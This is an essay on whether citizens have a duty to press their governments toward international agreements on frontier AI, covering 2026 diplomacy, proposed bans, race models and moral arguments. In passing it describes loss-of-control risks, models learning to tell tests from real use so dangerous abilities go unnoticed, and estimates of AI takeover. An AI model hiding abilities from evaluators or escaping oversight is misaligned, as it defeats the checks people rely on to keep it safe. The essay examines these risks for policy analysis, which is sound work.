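# Do individuals have a duty to press their governments to coordinate internationally on frontier AI?

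## What are governments being asked to agree on?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. General-purpose systems can write, program, analyse data and operate a computer, while others do a single job, such as reading X-rays. American and Chinese companies build most frontier systems. Because the effects of these systems easily cross borders, scientists, campaigners, company heads and lately some heads of government have called on states to coordinate. International coordination covers any arrangement between states that shapes the building of frontier AI, from an emergency hotline between two governments to a treaty.

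Whether individuals have a moral duty to press their governments to coordinate internationally on frontier AI is a fairly new question that philosophers have barely addressed directly. The closest work is on citizens' responsibility for what their states do, the duties of groups, and climate politics. Such a duty is hard to assess without knowing what citizens would be asking for, and people use the word "coordination" for requests that differ enormously in what a state would give up.

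The most ambitious requests concern superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks and which nobody has built. The word has become ambiguous since President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "super intelligence" was to be the new name for AI. American officials now write "SI" for AI of every kind, so an American text about "SI incidents" may concern an ordinary hacking tool.

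Legislators who want to ban superintelligence need a tighter definition, and they have not agreed on one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar define it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the non-profit ControlAI drafted for the British parliament, does not mention intelligence in its definition. It covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can neutralise, displace or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. An AI that outperformed every living mathematician but posed no threat to these institutions might well meet the first part of the American definition,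 but it would not meet ControlAI's.

Most of the requests are motivated by two fears, misuse and loss of control. On misuse, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The British government believes that AI tools enabled an attack that forced its work and pensions ministry to take services offline in November 2026. Loss of control means that a system acts in ways its makers did not intend and cannot stop. Testing protects against this less than it used to, because models are getting better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Companies also increasingly use AI to build new AI, and that process might one day involve hardly any people. Britain's AI Security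 Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in a letter that there is no reliable evidence that present safety techniques will suffice for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The institute believes that AI's capabilities could outrun human oversight, but says it is "highly uncertain" about this.

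### From an emergency line to a ban

The least demanding request is for an incident hotline. Two governments name officials to answer it and agree to warn each other when an AI system fails badly or someone uses one in a serious attack, so that an accident isn't mistaken for an act of war. A state that agrees to this can still build whatever AI it likes. How much it has promised depends on how "incident" is defined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would qualify for the one such channel that the United States and China have announced, or what each side would have to tell the other.

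Shared testing standards go further. Each state would need a public body able to examine frontier models, and states would have to agree on which dangers to test for and how. Stronger versions would also have states make their companies admit outside experts and report what goes wrong. Common tests would not by themselves oblige anyone to stop when a model fails. The UN's scientific panel on AI wants stronger independent evaluation and common standards, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. Some Chinese experts also favour this level of ambition. One, as summarised by the newsletter aisafetychina, calls a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" and recommends exchanges on safety evaluation, joint exercises and work on common terminology. Testing capacity is uneven. The American testing body gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its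 British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press (2026).

To slow AI development, which people in the industry call "pacing", a government needs powers that most states lack. It must be able to find out who holds large amounts of computing power, require approval before a company trains or releases a model, and order a halt. ControlAI's draft contains several of these powers. Designated suppliers of computing power would keep registers of their customers, and a minister could issue suspension notices. To slow down together, several states would have to use such powers at the same time and let each other see that they are doing so. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, favours pacing, but Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his view that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects linked to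 the Chinese Communist Party. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

States can also agree on limits, which are particular things none of them will do however fast the technology moves. One example is a commitment to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. States could also rule out research in which AI systems design their own successors without a person approving each main stage, which ControlAI's draft would make a crime in Britain. Unlike a rule for industry, a limit can bind a state's own armed forces and laboratories as well as its companies. But it is narrow, so a state that keeps the nuclear commitment may still develop AI as fast as it can for every other use.

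The most far-reaching proposal is a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI wants Britain to seek an agreement under which every party would prohibit its development and use, restrict the computing power and AI capabilities that lead towards it, and accept inspections that give reasonable assurance of compliance. The parties would also take steps to bring in states that stayed out. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, describes a coalition of strong countries that starts from bilateral deals and is backed by deterrence and the West's control over advanced chips, with no global regulator. Miotti rejects pacing because, in Miotti's view, slower development would still lead to superintelligence. Some others who call for a ban want less. A guest commentator for the defence institute RUSI recalls joining more than 800 prominent figures in 2025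 in calling for a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until there is scientific consensus. Sanders and Casar want a permanent prohibition.

These requests leave open which other states a government should coordinate with. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which covers action against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. Asked about it, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to closed, exclusive groupings, according to the American public broadcaster VOA (2026). Governments that sign such a declaration are coordinating on frontier AI, but most people who campaign for coordination want agreements that include rival states.

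### Where things stand in December 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel ended after the change of administration in Washington. More than two years passed without another official round, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls remarkable given the pace of the technology. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart the dialogue.

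They supplied some detail in September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel between the two governments for SI incidents. It said both sides had agreed to use Trump's new term. The Chinese State Council's statement, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one, has the same content but keeps the word "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. By mid-November the incident channel was still not operating, and the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to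 VOA, citing Reuters.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. What they agreed about AI is known mainly from later comments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports this alongside an account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's account is vaguer than Bessent's and describes a proposal by Xi, not a joint commitment. A second VOA article notes that no written statement from the talks contains the military agreement.

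The next day Trump told reporters that the two leaders would "do some joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody said what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump, Xi and President Putin did issue a joint statement, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists only UN reform, nuclear risk, energy supplies and international courts as its subjects. An unwritten understanding between two presidents may still restrain their armed forces, but no outsider can say what would count as breaking it, so citizens of either country have little to hold their government to. The next opportunity is the G20 summit of the world's largest economies in Miami on 14–15 December, which Trump expects Xi to attend, according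 to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami meeting, and on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI would top its agenda. Burnham wants leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" at a summit in that city on 27–28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* names four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts must be able to check on developers; and the public must be able to trust that AI serves good ends. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the Miami meeting. Compared with the requests above, the British proposal is mostly a plan for testing and disclosure, though the demand for human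 control could become an agreed limit if the parties ever define it. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, adds that the compact will need American and Chinese approval and that few people know what form it will take.

The United Nations process has the widest membership but has so far produced the least commitment. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. According to the UN's announcement (2026), the panel says policymakers need solid evidence to govern AI well but may lose the chance to act if they wait for it. Days later, delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Judging by CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*,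 they talked a good deal about unequal access to AI, computing capacity in poorer countries, human rights and children. Many governments, then, want a share of the technology as well as protection from it. A second Dialogue follows in New York on 3–4 May 2027, and its co-chairs must also hold talks between governments towards "common understandings" on priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) points out that states still disagree about the scope and institutional form of AI governance.

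Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced ControlAI's bill in the House of Commons on 8 September. Under ControlAI's draft, anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops superintelligence in Britain could go to prison for life. The Home Secretary "must seek to secure" a worldwide prohibition, convene or co-convene ministers from other countries at least twice a year, and report to Parliament on progress. Sobel argues in PoliticsHome that a superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. More than 70 parliamentarians have urged Burnham to adopt the bill, but the government will not support it. It is a private member's bill, and the law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that such bills very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers remain open to narrower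 measures on national security.

Sanders and Casar presented their bill two weeks later. Besides the permanent ban, it would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would then require federal approval before deployment. The maximum penalty would be 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Most of its provisions are domestic, but Sanders says that avoiding the most dangerous AI will eventually require cooperation with China, and compares the task to Reagan's nuclear treaty with Gorbachev.

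Much depends on President Trump, who has spoken both for and against guardrails on AI. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and he has declared the United States opposed to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it", and the announcement of joint guardrails with Xi followed. He may have changed his mind, or he may still dislike multilateral rules but like deals between two leaders. The second reading fits the record a little better, since nothing in his recent remarks welcomes a wider agreement.

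At home the administration has moved towards voluntary oversight. On 3 December its officials met companies that have signed a White House accord on AI, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. No other state is a party to these arrangements, but such audits could one day make it easier to check a promise made to another state.

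### What a duty is, and whose

A duty to press for one of these agreements is more than a good thing to do, because others may fairly complain if someone neglects a duty. Lending a neighbour a ladder is a good deed that nobody can demand, but a neighbour who borrows the ladder has a duty to return it, and the owner may fairly complain if they don't. Many people would admire someone who spends weekends campaigning for an AI treaty, but that doesn't settle whether a person who does nothing has failed in a duty.

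Most duties can give way to weightier moral reasons. Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend at noon, but finds an injured cyclist on the way and stays until the ambulance comes. She is right to stay, but her promise still gave her a real moral reason to go, which is why she owes her friend an explanation. Philosophers call such duties *pro tanto*. If there is a duty to speak up about frontier AI, it is surely of this kind, and a man nursing a dying parent may rightly decide not to write to his MP.

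Duties also differ in how much choice they leave. A debtor must pay a particular person a particular amount on a particular day. The duty to help people in need leaves open whom to help, when, and exactly how much, though someone who never helped anybody would clearly have failed in it. This is an *imperfect* duty, which doesn't mean a weak one. It can be very weighty and still leave a person free to choose between giving money and giving time.

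Only states can sign international agreements, so a state's duty to coordinate on frontier AI, if it has one, does not by itself give any citizen a duty. A further argument is needed to show that citizens must press their governments to act. Suppose a town council has a duty to keep a bridge safe. A resident cannot repair the bridge and wrongs nobody by failing to. Whether she must call the council when she sees a crack is a separate question. Someone could firmly believe in the council's duty and still deny hers, on the ground that she pays her taxes and inspecting bridges is the council's job.

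That argument often relies on the idea that a group can have a duty. If a tree has fallen on a man and it takes six people to lift it, six bystanders may together have a duty that none of them could fulfil alone. This is a *collective* duty, and each bystander's duty to take hold of the trunk is a *contributory* one. If the bystanders are strangers and nobody has organised them, the first thing any of them should do is call the others over. The philosopher Elizabeth Cripps calls a duty to help bring about collective action or institutions that do not yet exist a *promotional* duty. Since most of the agreements in question do not exist yet either, this looks like the closest fit for a citizen, whose duty would be to try to bring them about. ControlAI's draft would put the Home Secretary under a similar legal duty, to seek a treaty without any guarantee of getting one.

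So there are three questions to answer. Do individuals have a duty to press their governments to coordinate on frontier AI? If they do, how strong is it compared with their other duties, including what else they should ask of their country's foreign policy? And which of these agreements should they press for, and by what means?

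## Do states have a duty to coordinate on frontier AI?

Citizens can hardly have a duty to press for agreements on frontier AI if their governments have no good reason to seek them. There are four main arguments that governments do. They start from different premises and don't all support the same agreements.

### Four arguments for a duty

A government must protect its own people from serious dangers when it can do so at a reasonable cost. Few would dispute this. The first argument for a duty to coordinate adds two premises, that frontier AI is such a danger and that states can reduce it more effectively together than separately. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, support the argument with the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety. They count only events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They use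 the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. If the risk stays constant, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures, from vaccine development to AI safety research, that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that these would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the range the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted at 7% a year. About 80% of it goes to people alive today, so the case for the measures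 doesn't depend on caring about distant generations. Cooperation makes more measures worth funding. On these assumptions, a $1 trillion measure with the same effect would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of states could sensibly split the bill.

The AI part of the programme costs at most about $10 billion and mainly pays for research, so the calculation doesn't show that slowing AI down would be worthwhile. By the same arithmetic, an agreement that cut the risk by a full percentage point would be worth about $6.5 trillion to Americans. That would cover extensive inspections, but it might not cover the cost of a decades-long ban if the ban held back growth as much as AI's supporters expect. The assumed 0.1-point cut in risk is also a judgement, though Shulman and Thornley think the true effect is probably nearer 0.5 points.

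The second argument is that it is generally wrong to expose people, including those abroad, to a grave and avoidable risk without their consent. If a man keeps explosives in a shed that backs on to his neighbours' gardens, they can fairly complain that he didn't ask them, even if he has a good use for the explosives and the shed never blows up. A government that lets companies build systems nobody can reliably control exposes foreigners to such a risk, and they cannot vote that government out.

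Putting strangers at risk without asking them can be acceptable, as it is with driving, where most people who bear the risks also use the roads and the same rules protect them all. The risks of frontier AI are much more one-sided, since a few countries host the developers and every country is exposed. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, points out that many developing countries are among the most vulnerable to AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their infrastructure is weakly defended. Their people may also gain a good deal from AI, but receiving a benefit they never asked for doesn't mean they consented to the risk. This argument applies mainly to the United States and China. It gives them a reason to be careful whatever other countries do, and a reason to negotiate, since people abroad can have a say only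 if their governments take part in the talks.

A third argument comes from international law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Its main premise is the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage that may be serious or irreversible. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that the principle now extends to public health and dangerous technologies, and that it includes a duty to cooperate with other states. They combine it with the right to life, which forbids states to take life arbitrarily and, on their reading, also requires states to protect people from threats that private companies create. This duty to protect is important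 because human rights law doesn't bind companies directly.

It is uncertain whether a court would agree. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international tribunal had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law, and at least one legal scholar limits it to the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite both views and side with the broader reading. Even if a court rejected the legal principle, the moral idea behind it would still hold. If waiting for proof could mean waiting until it is too late, a government shouldn't insist on proof. But the principle doesn't specify a particular measure, since "cost-effective" could describe almost anything from a testing office to a treaty.

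The fourth argument comes from Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant held that people who live side by side without a common law wrong one another even if nobody attacks, because each is at the mercy of what the others think right. They therefore have a duty to leave that condition and accept shared rules. Kant thought states were in the same position and had a similar duty, but he proposed a voluntary league because he feared that a world state would become despotic. Today each government that hosts frontier developers decides by itself when a model is safe enough for the rest of the world. On Kant's view, there is something wrong with this even when the government decides well.

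A bleaker version of the argument draws on Thomas Hobbes, who thought that only a powerful authority could stop people from ruining one another. In *The case for global governance of AI*, Coeckelbergh (2024) describes the Hobbesian case, in which states without a global authority race to the bottom, but finds it unnecessary. Even if Europe regulates well, people in places without such rules remain unprotected, and Coeckelbergh considers that reason enough for global rules. Kant's argument has the advantage of not depending on how likely a catastrophe is. But that also means it applies just as well to satellites or fishing, so it gives states little help in setting priorities.

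### When does restraint pay?

The same practical doubt applies to all four arguments, because a state that holds back while its rival races may protect nobody and lose a great deal. A simple game shows when that doubt is decisive.

Two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or to race. If both restrain, each gets 6. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 4, because they spend heavily and neither pulls ahead. If at least one state races, there is also a chance *p* of a catastrophe that leaves each state with −40 instead. Racing alone therefore has an expected payoff of 10 × (1 − *p*) − 40 × *p* = 10 − 50*p*, which is more than the 6 from mutual restraint only if *p* is below 0.08.

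| Chance of catastrophe | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Confidence in the other's restraint needed to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 7.5 | 1.8 | −2 | No level is enough |
| 10% | 6 | 5 | −0.4 | −4 | 78% |
| 20% | 6 | 0 | −4.8 | −8 | 35% |

When the risk is below 8%, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer mutual restraint, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 8%, a state that expects its rival to hold back does best to hold back too, so mutual restraint is stable once it exists. But a state that expects its rival to race should still race, however high the risk, because the catastrophe threatens it either way and racing gives it a chance at a payoff of 4 instead of 0. Mutual restraint above 8% therefore requires trust, and the last column shows how much.

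The 8% threshold comes from invented payoffs. It would fall to 2% if a government put the loss from a catastrophe at 190 instead of 40, and rise to 20% if it put the loss at 10, so two governments could agree about the odds and still disagree about whether to race.

Inspections make a deal easier to keep. Suppose a state that breaks the deal might be caught early enough for the other to start racing too, leaving the cheat with 4 instead of 10. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of detection is a little over one in four. With no risk of catastrophe, the chance must be two in three. So states that disagree about the danger could still keep a deal if they could check on each other well enough.

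The game is about interests, but it also bears on duties. A government that cared only about its own people could justify racing alone at a 5% risk of catastrophe. One that gave foreigners' losses equal weight could not, because mutual restraint gives the two countries 12 in total, while a lone racer's success gives them at most 10, even before counting the risk of catastrophe. Some races are therefore wrong under the second argument but permissible under the first. The second argument doesn't oblige a state to hold back while the other races, since in this game that makes nobody safer.

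Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion with a richer model. Their two states choose between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence, and one may be ahead. A state that wins the race by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing has none. A state should pause, given that its rival pauses, if

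*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

Here *C* is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, *W* is how much of the prize the winner keeps from the loser (from 0 to 1), and *s* is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, set at 0.85. *P* is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. *B* measures the boost from racing, which shrinks as uncertainty about the technology grows. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6. Under a companion formula, a state should pause even against a racing rival if *C* is above about 8.9. Between these thresholds, whether a state should pause depends on whether it trusts its rival to pause too. In the simpler game, the loss from a catastrophe is four times a lone winner's gain, which falls in that middle range.

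In the simpler game, a state never gains by pausing while its rival races. In Roussel and colleagues' model, however, the state that pauses still has a small chance of winning the race and preventing the catastrophe, so a government that feared the catastrophe enough would pause alone. They also find a case in which the leading state would be willing to pause but the state behind would not, because racing is its only chance of catching up. The United States may therefore find it harder to persuade China to pause as its lead grows.

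Roussel and colleagues take their 15% from surveys of AI researchers, with some interpretation, and they model the contest as a game in which two players each move once. They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. Much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has since revoked. The trend is less certain than they suggest, but their model doesn't depend on it.

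### What a strong agreement would contain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out such an agreement in full. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely. The two countries would be the first members of the coalition's governing council. They would offer other states benefits for joining, such as access to AI infrastructure, and use sanctions if those didn't work.

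The draft would bar developers from training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for anything above 10^22. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing models. To check compliance, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips and keep any group larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Because better algorithms can make up for fewer chips, states would also prohibit some research.

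Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would forgo useful AI, give up America's lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and open some new paths to authoritarian power. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing is worse. They also say that the political will doesn't exist yet, and that advances in AI could make the draft less effective than it would have been when they wrote it.

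The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a gentler agreement, called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, each country would regulate its own companies, developers would publish nearly all their research, and everyone could verify what the others were doing. AI would still improve quickly by ordinary standards.

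Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, has estimated how much a deal of this kind would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of a think tank that lobbies policymakers, reports the figures. Greenblatt first put the risk at about 45% in roughly today's conditions, with perhaps ten people in each company working to put safety measures in place, and at about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement with a slowdown. Greenblatt later raised the second figure to about 19%, which lowers the relative reduction from 84% to 58%. Even the revised figure assumes a nearly ideal agreement. Kokotajlo's figure for a total catastrophe under Plan A is similar, at about 15%.

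These are one forecaster's judgements, and the revision from 7% to 19% shows how uncertain they are. Greenblatt came second out of 413 entrants in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, but skill at predicting next year's models may not carry over to an event that has never happened. The direction of the estimates is more believable than their size. The game above also assumed that mutual restraint was perfectly safe. If it instead carries the revised 19% chance of catastrophe, and racing carries 45%, mutual restraint is worth −2.7 and racing alone −12.5. Restraint is still much the better choice, but a government that signed would continue to face a serious risk of catastrophe.

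### Objections

Monitoring chips, which are harder to copy and hide than software, partly answers the common complaint that nobody could verify such a deal. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. Monitoring these centres would work well for large training runs but poorly for research, because a few clever people can develop a new algorithm without one. To find them, Scher and colleagues have to rely on legal prohibitions, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Ryan recalls that the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for biological weapons in 2001, after years of negotiation, and concludes that states should start designing inspections early.

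A state might also cheat or leave the agreement. Kokotajlo thinks a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. He worries more that the agreement would collapse. Chips would accumulate during the years of restraint, so the race that followed could go much faster than the one the agreement had prevented. He proposes that states destroy the data centres they have built since signing. A government seems unlikely to do this calmly in the middle of a crisis, and its rival seems even less likely to trust it to. Short agreements that states renew often, with limits on how many new chips they build, would leave less to destroy. This objection counts against long pauses with no plan for ending them, but hardly at all against shared testing.

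Delaying AI development would also postpone its benefits. If AI would soon cure a disease, some patients would die because of the delay. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who contrasts "the certainty of substantial benefits" with a danger that experts dispute. They reply by citing Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, but one who accepts a large margin of safety when a risk is catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability. People could also keep using existing AI during a delay. Kokotajlo believes that even without further improvement, today's systems would change the world over 20 years as much as the internet did.

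Those replies make the loss look smaller, but some of it remains. If a long ban lowered the payoff from mutual restraint in the game from 6 to 3, a state would be tempted to race alone at any risk of catastrophe up to 14%. A proposal to ban development for several decades therefore needs a stronger case than a proposal for two extra years of testing.

Some people fear international control of AI more than the dangers it is meant to prevent. A body that knows where every powerful chip is and can forbid research would be very useful to an authoritarian government. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but doubts that the American government is competent or disinterested enough to trust with early, sweeping powers, which could lock in bad rules. Supporters of an agreement answer that racing concentrates power too. Kokotajlo warns that a president or a few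 executives with an army of superhuman AIs could end American democracy, which nobody could do with nuclear weapons. Coeckelbergh adds that global governance doesn't require a world government, since states can also work through councils and agreements.

Both sides have a point, and the details of the agreement matter especially here. Plan A spreads power out by having each state regulate its own companies and by making their research public. The draft by Scher and colleagues starts with two governments deciding what everyone else may study. People in Brazil or Nigeria might reasonably ask why this treats them any better than the AI race does, and Kant, who worried about despotism, would probably have raised the same question.

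The objection with most support in Washington is that democracies should stay ahead in AI. In an essay of June 2026, Amodei argues that a country even three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, and that AI may allow permanent repression. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members, denies them to adversaries and coordinates on safety. Other countries could join once they met its standards. The fear of falling behind is reasonable. In the game, the loser of a race gets 0, but someone who expects to live under a foreign dictatorship as a result might rate that outcome below 0.

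Ryan answers that an engineered disease would not stop at the coalition's borders. States also have to inspect the places where the danger is, including some in countries they distrust. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency were built for rivals as well as allies. A lead can still be useful because it gives a country time to be careful and something to bargain with. But a lead kept only by racing doesn't protect a country's people from its own systems. A country can reasonably refuse to pause alone, but rejecting a verified deal with China is much harder to defend unless one thinks the risk of catastrophe is very low.

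Some people do think that, because they see AI as a normal technology that will spread slowly and cause problems that companies, courts and regulators can handle as they arise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, responding to Plan A, described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence means near-omnipotence and people who don't. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects superintelligence soon but agrees that anyone who doesn't should oppose the plan. That seems right, since there is little case for slowing down or banning anything if *p* is close to zero.

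One part of this view, the forecast that AI progress is about to stall, now deserves little weight because, as Kokotajlo notes, AI has overcome within a couple of years every barrier that sceptics named. The claim that very capable AI would still be manageable is harder to dismiss, but someone who believes it can still want states to warn each other about AI-assisted attacks and compare test results. Coeckelbergh, who is suspicious of talk about superintelligence and of the executives who promote it, supports global governance because of risks such as military use, manipulation and lost jobs.

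### Which agreements should states seek?

States have a duty to set up incident lines and shared testing, and to keep nuclear decisions under human control. All four arguments support these steps, which require few sacrifices and hardly any trust, and make sense even if the chance of catastrophe is well below 8%. The duty includes coordinating with rivals, because an incident line between allies does little to prevent a war. A coalition of democracies can be a sensible start, but it doesn't fulfil its members' duties to the people it leaves out.

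Governments already have a duty to prepare for slowing down together by finding out where the chips are, developing ways to inspect them and discussing what would count as a reason to stop. Inspections take time to design, and the game suggests that good ones could make restraint stable even between governments that disagree about the danger. Governments have a duty to slow down if the chance of catastrophe is more than a few per cent and each side can see that the other is slowing too. The second condition clearly isn't met, though many of the researchers in the surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite would say that the first already is.

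The case for a ban on superintelligence has to meet both conditions and three more. The danger must be great enough to outweigh decades of lost benefits, the states bound by the ban must have had a say in writing it, and there must be a way to end it when the science improves. A government that takes the risk seriously ought to negotiate in good faith towards such an agreement and find out whether it can work. It has no duty to sign the draft by Scher and colleagues as it stands. Greenblatt believes partial or less well executed versions of Plan A would still help, so a government need not hold out for the ideal treaty.

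None of this obliges a state to stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Kokotajlo is a little more hopeful about acting first, because Chinese developers build on American work and would slow down too. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. Even without a treaty, the United States owes foreigners at least some care in how it handles AI at home, because it imposes risk on them.

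Most states have no frontier developers to restrain, so their duty is different. They can help build the inspection system, offer neutral experts, refuse to shelter companies that want to escape the rules, and press the two leading powers, the United States and China, to talk. Britain's plans for its G20 presidency are an example. A middle power may not change what those two countries do, but its government has a reason to try because its own people are exposed to the result.

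## Why would a state's duty become a duty of its citizens?

Suppose the United States has a duty to negotiate with China about inspections and hotlines for AI incidents. A nurse in Ohio cannot conduct those negotiations, and she had no part in letting companies in California build frontier AI. If she has a duty to press her government to negotiate, it is either because something ties her to her government's duty or because she has a reason of her own. Philosophers have proposed both kinds of reason, mostly in writing about poverty, war and climate change.

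### Helping to build just institutions

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls held that everyone has a "natural duty of justice", whether or not they have promised or joined anything. This duty requires them to support and comply with just institutions that already apply to them, and to help establish just arrangements that don't exist yet, at least when they can do so "without too much cost to ourselves".

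This demand to help build new institutions is the one that matters for frontier AI. If people abroad have a claim to a say in the risks of frontier AI, anyone who can, with modest sacrifice, help create institutions that give them that say ought to do so. But the duty extends only to *just* institutions, so someone who thinks a council run by Washington and Beijing would treat everyone else unfairly has no duty of justice to campaign for it, even if it would make the world safer.

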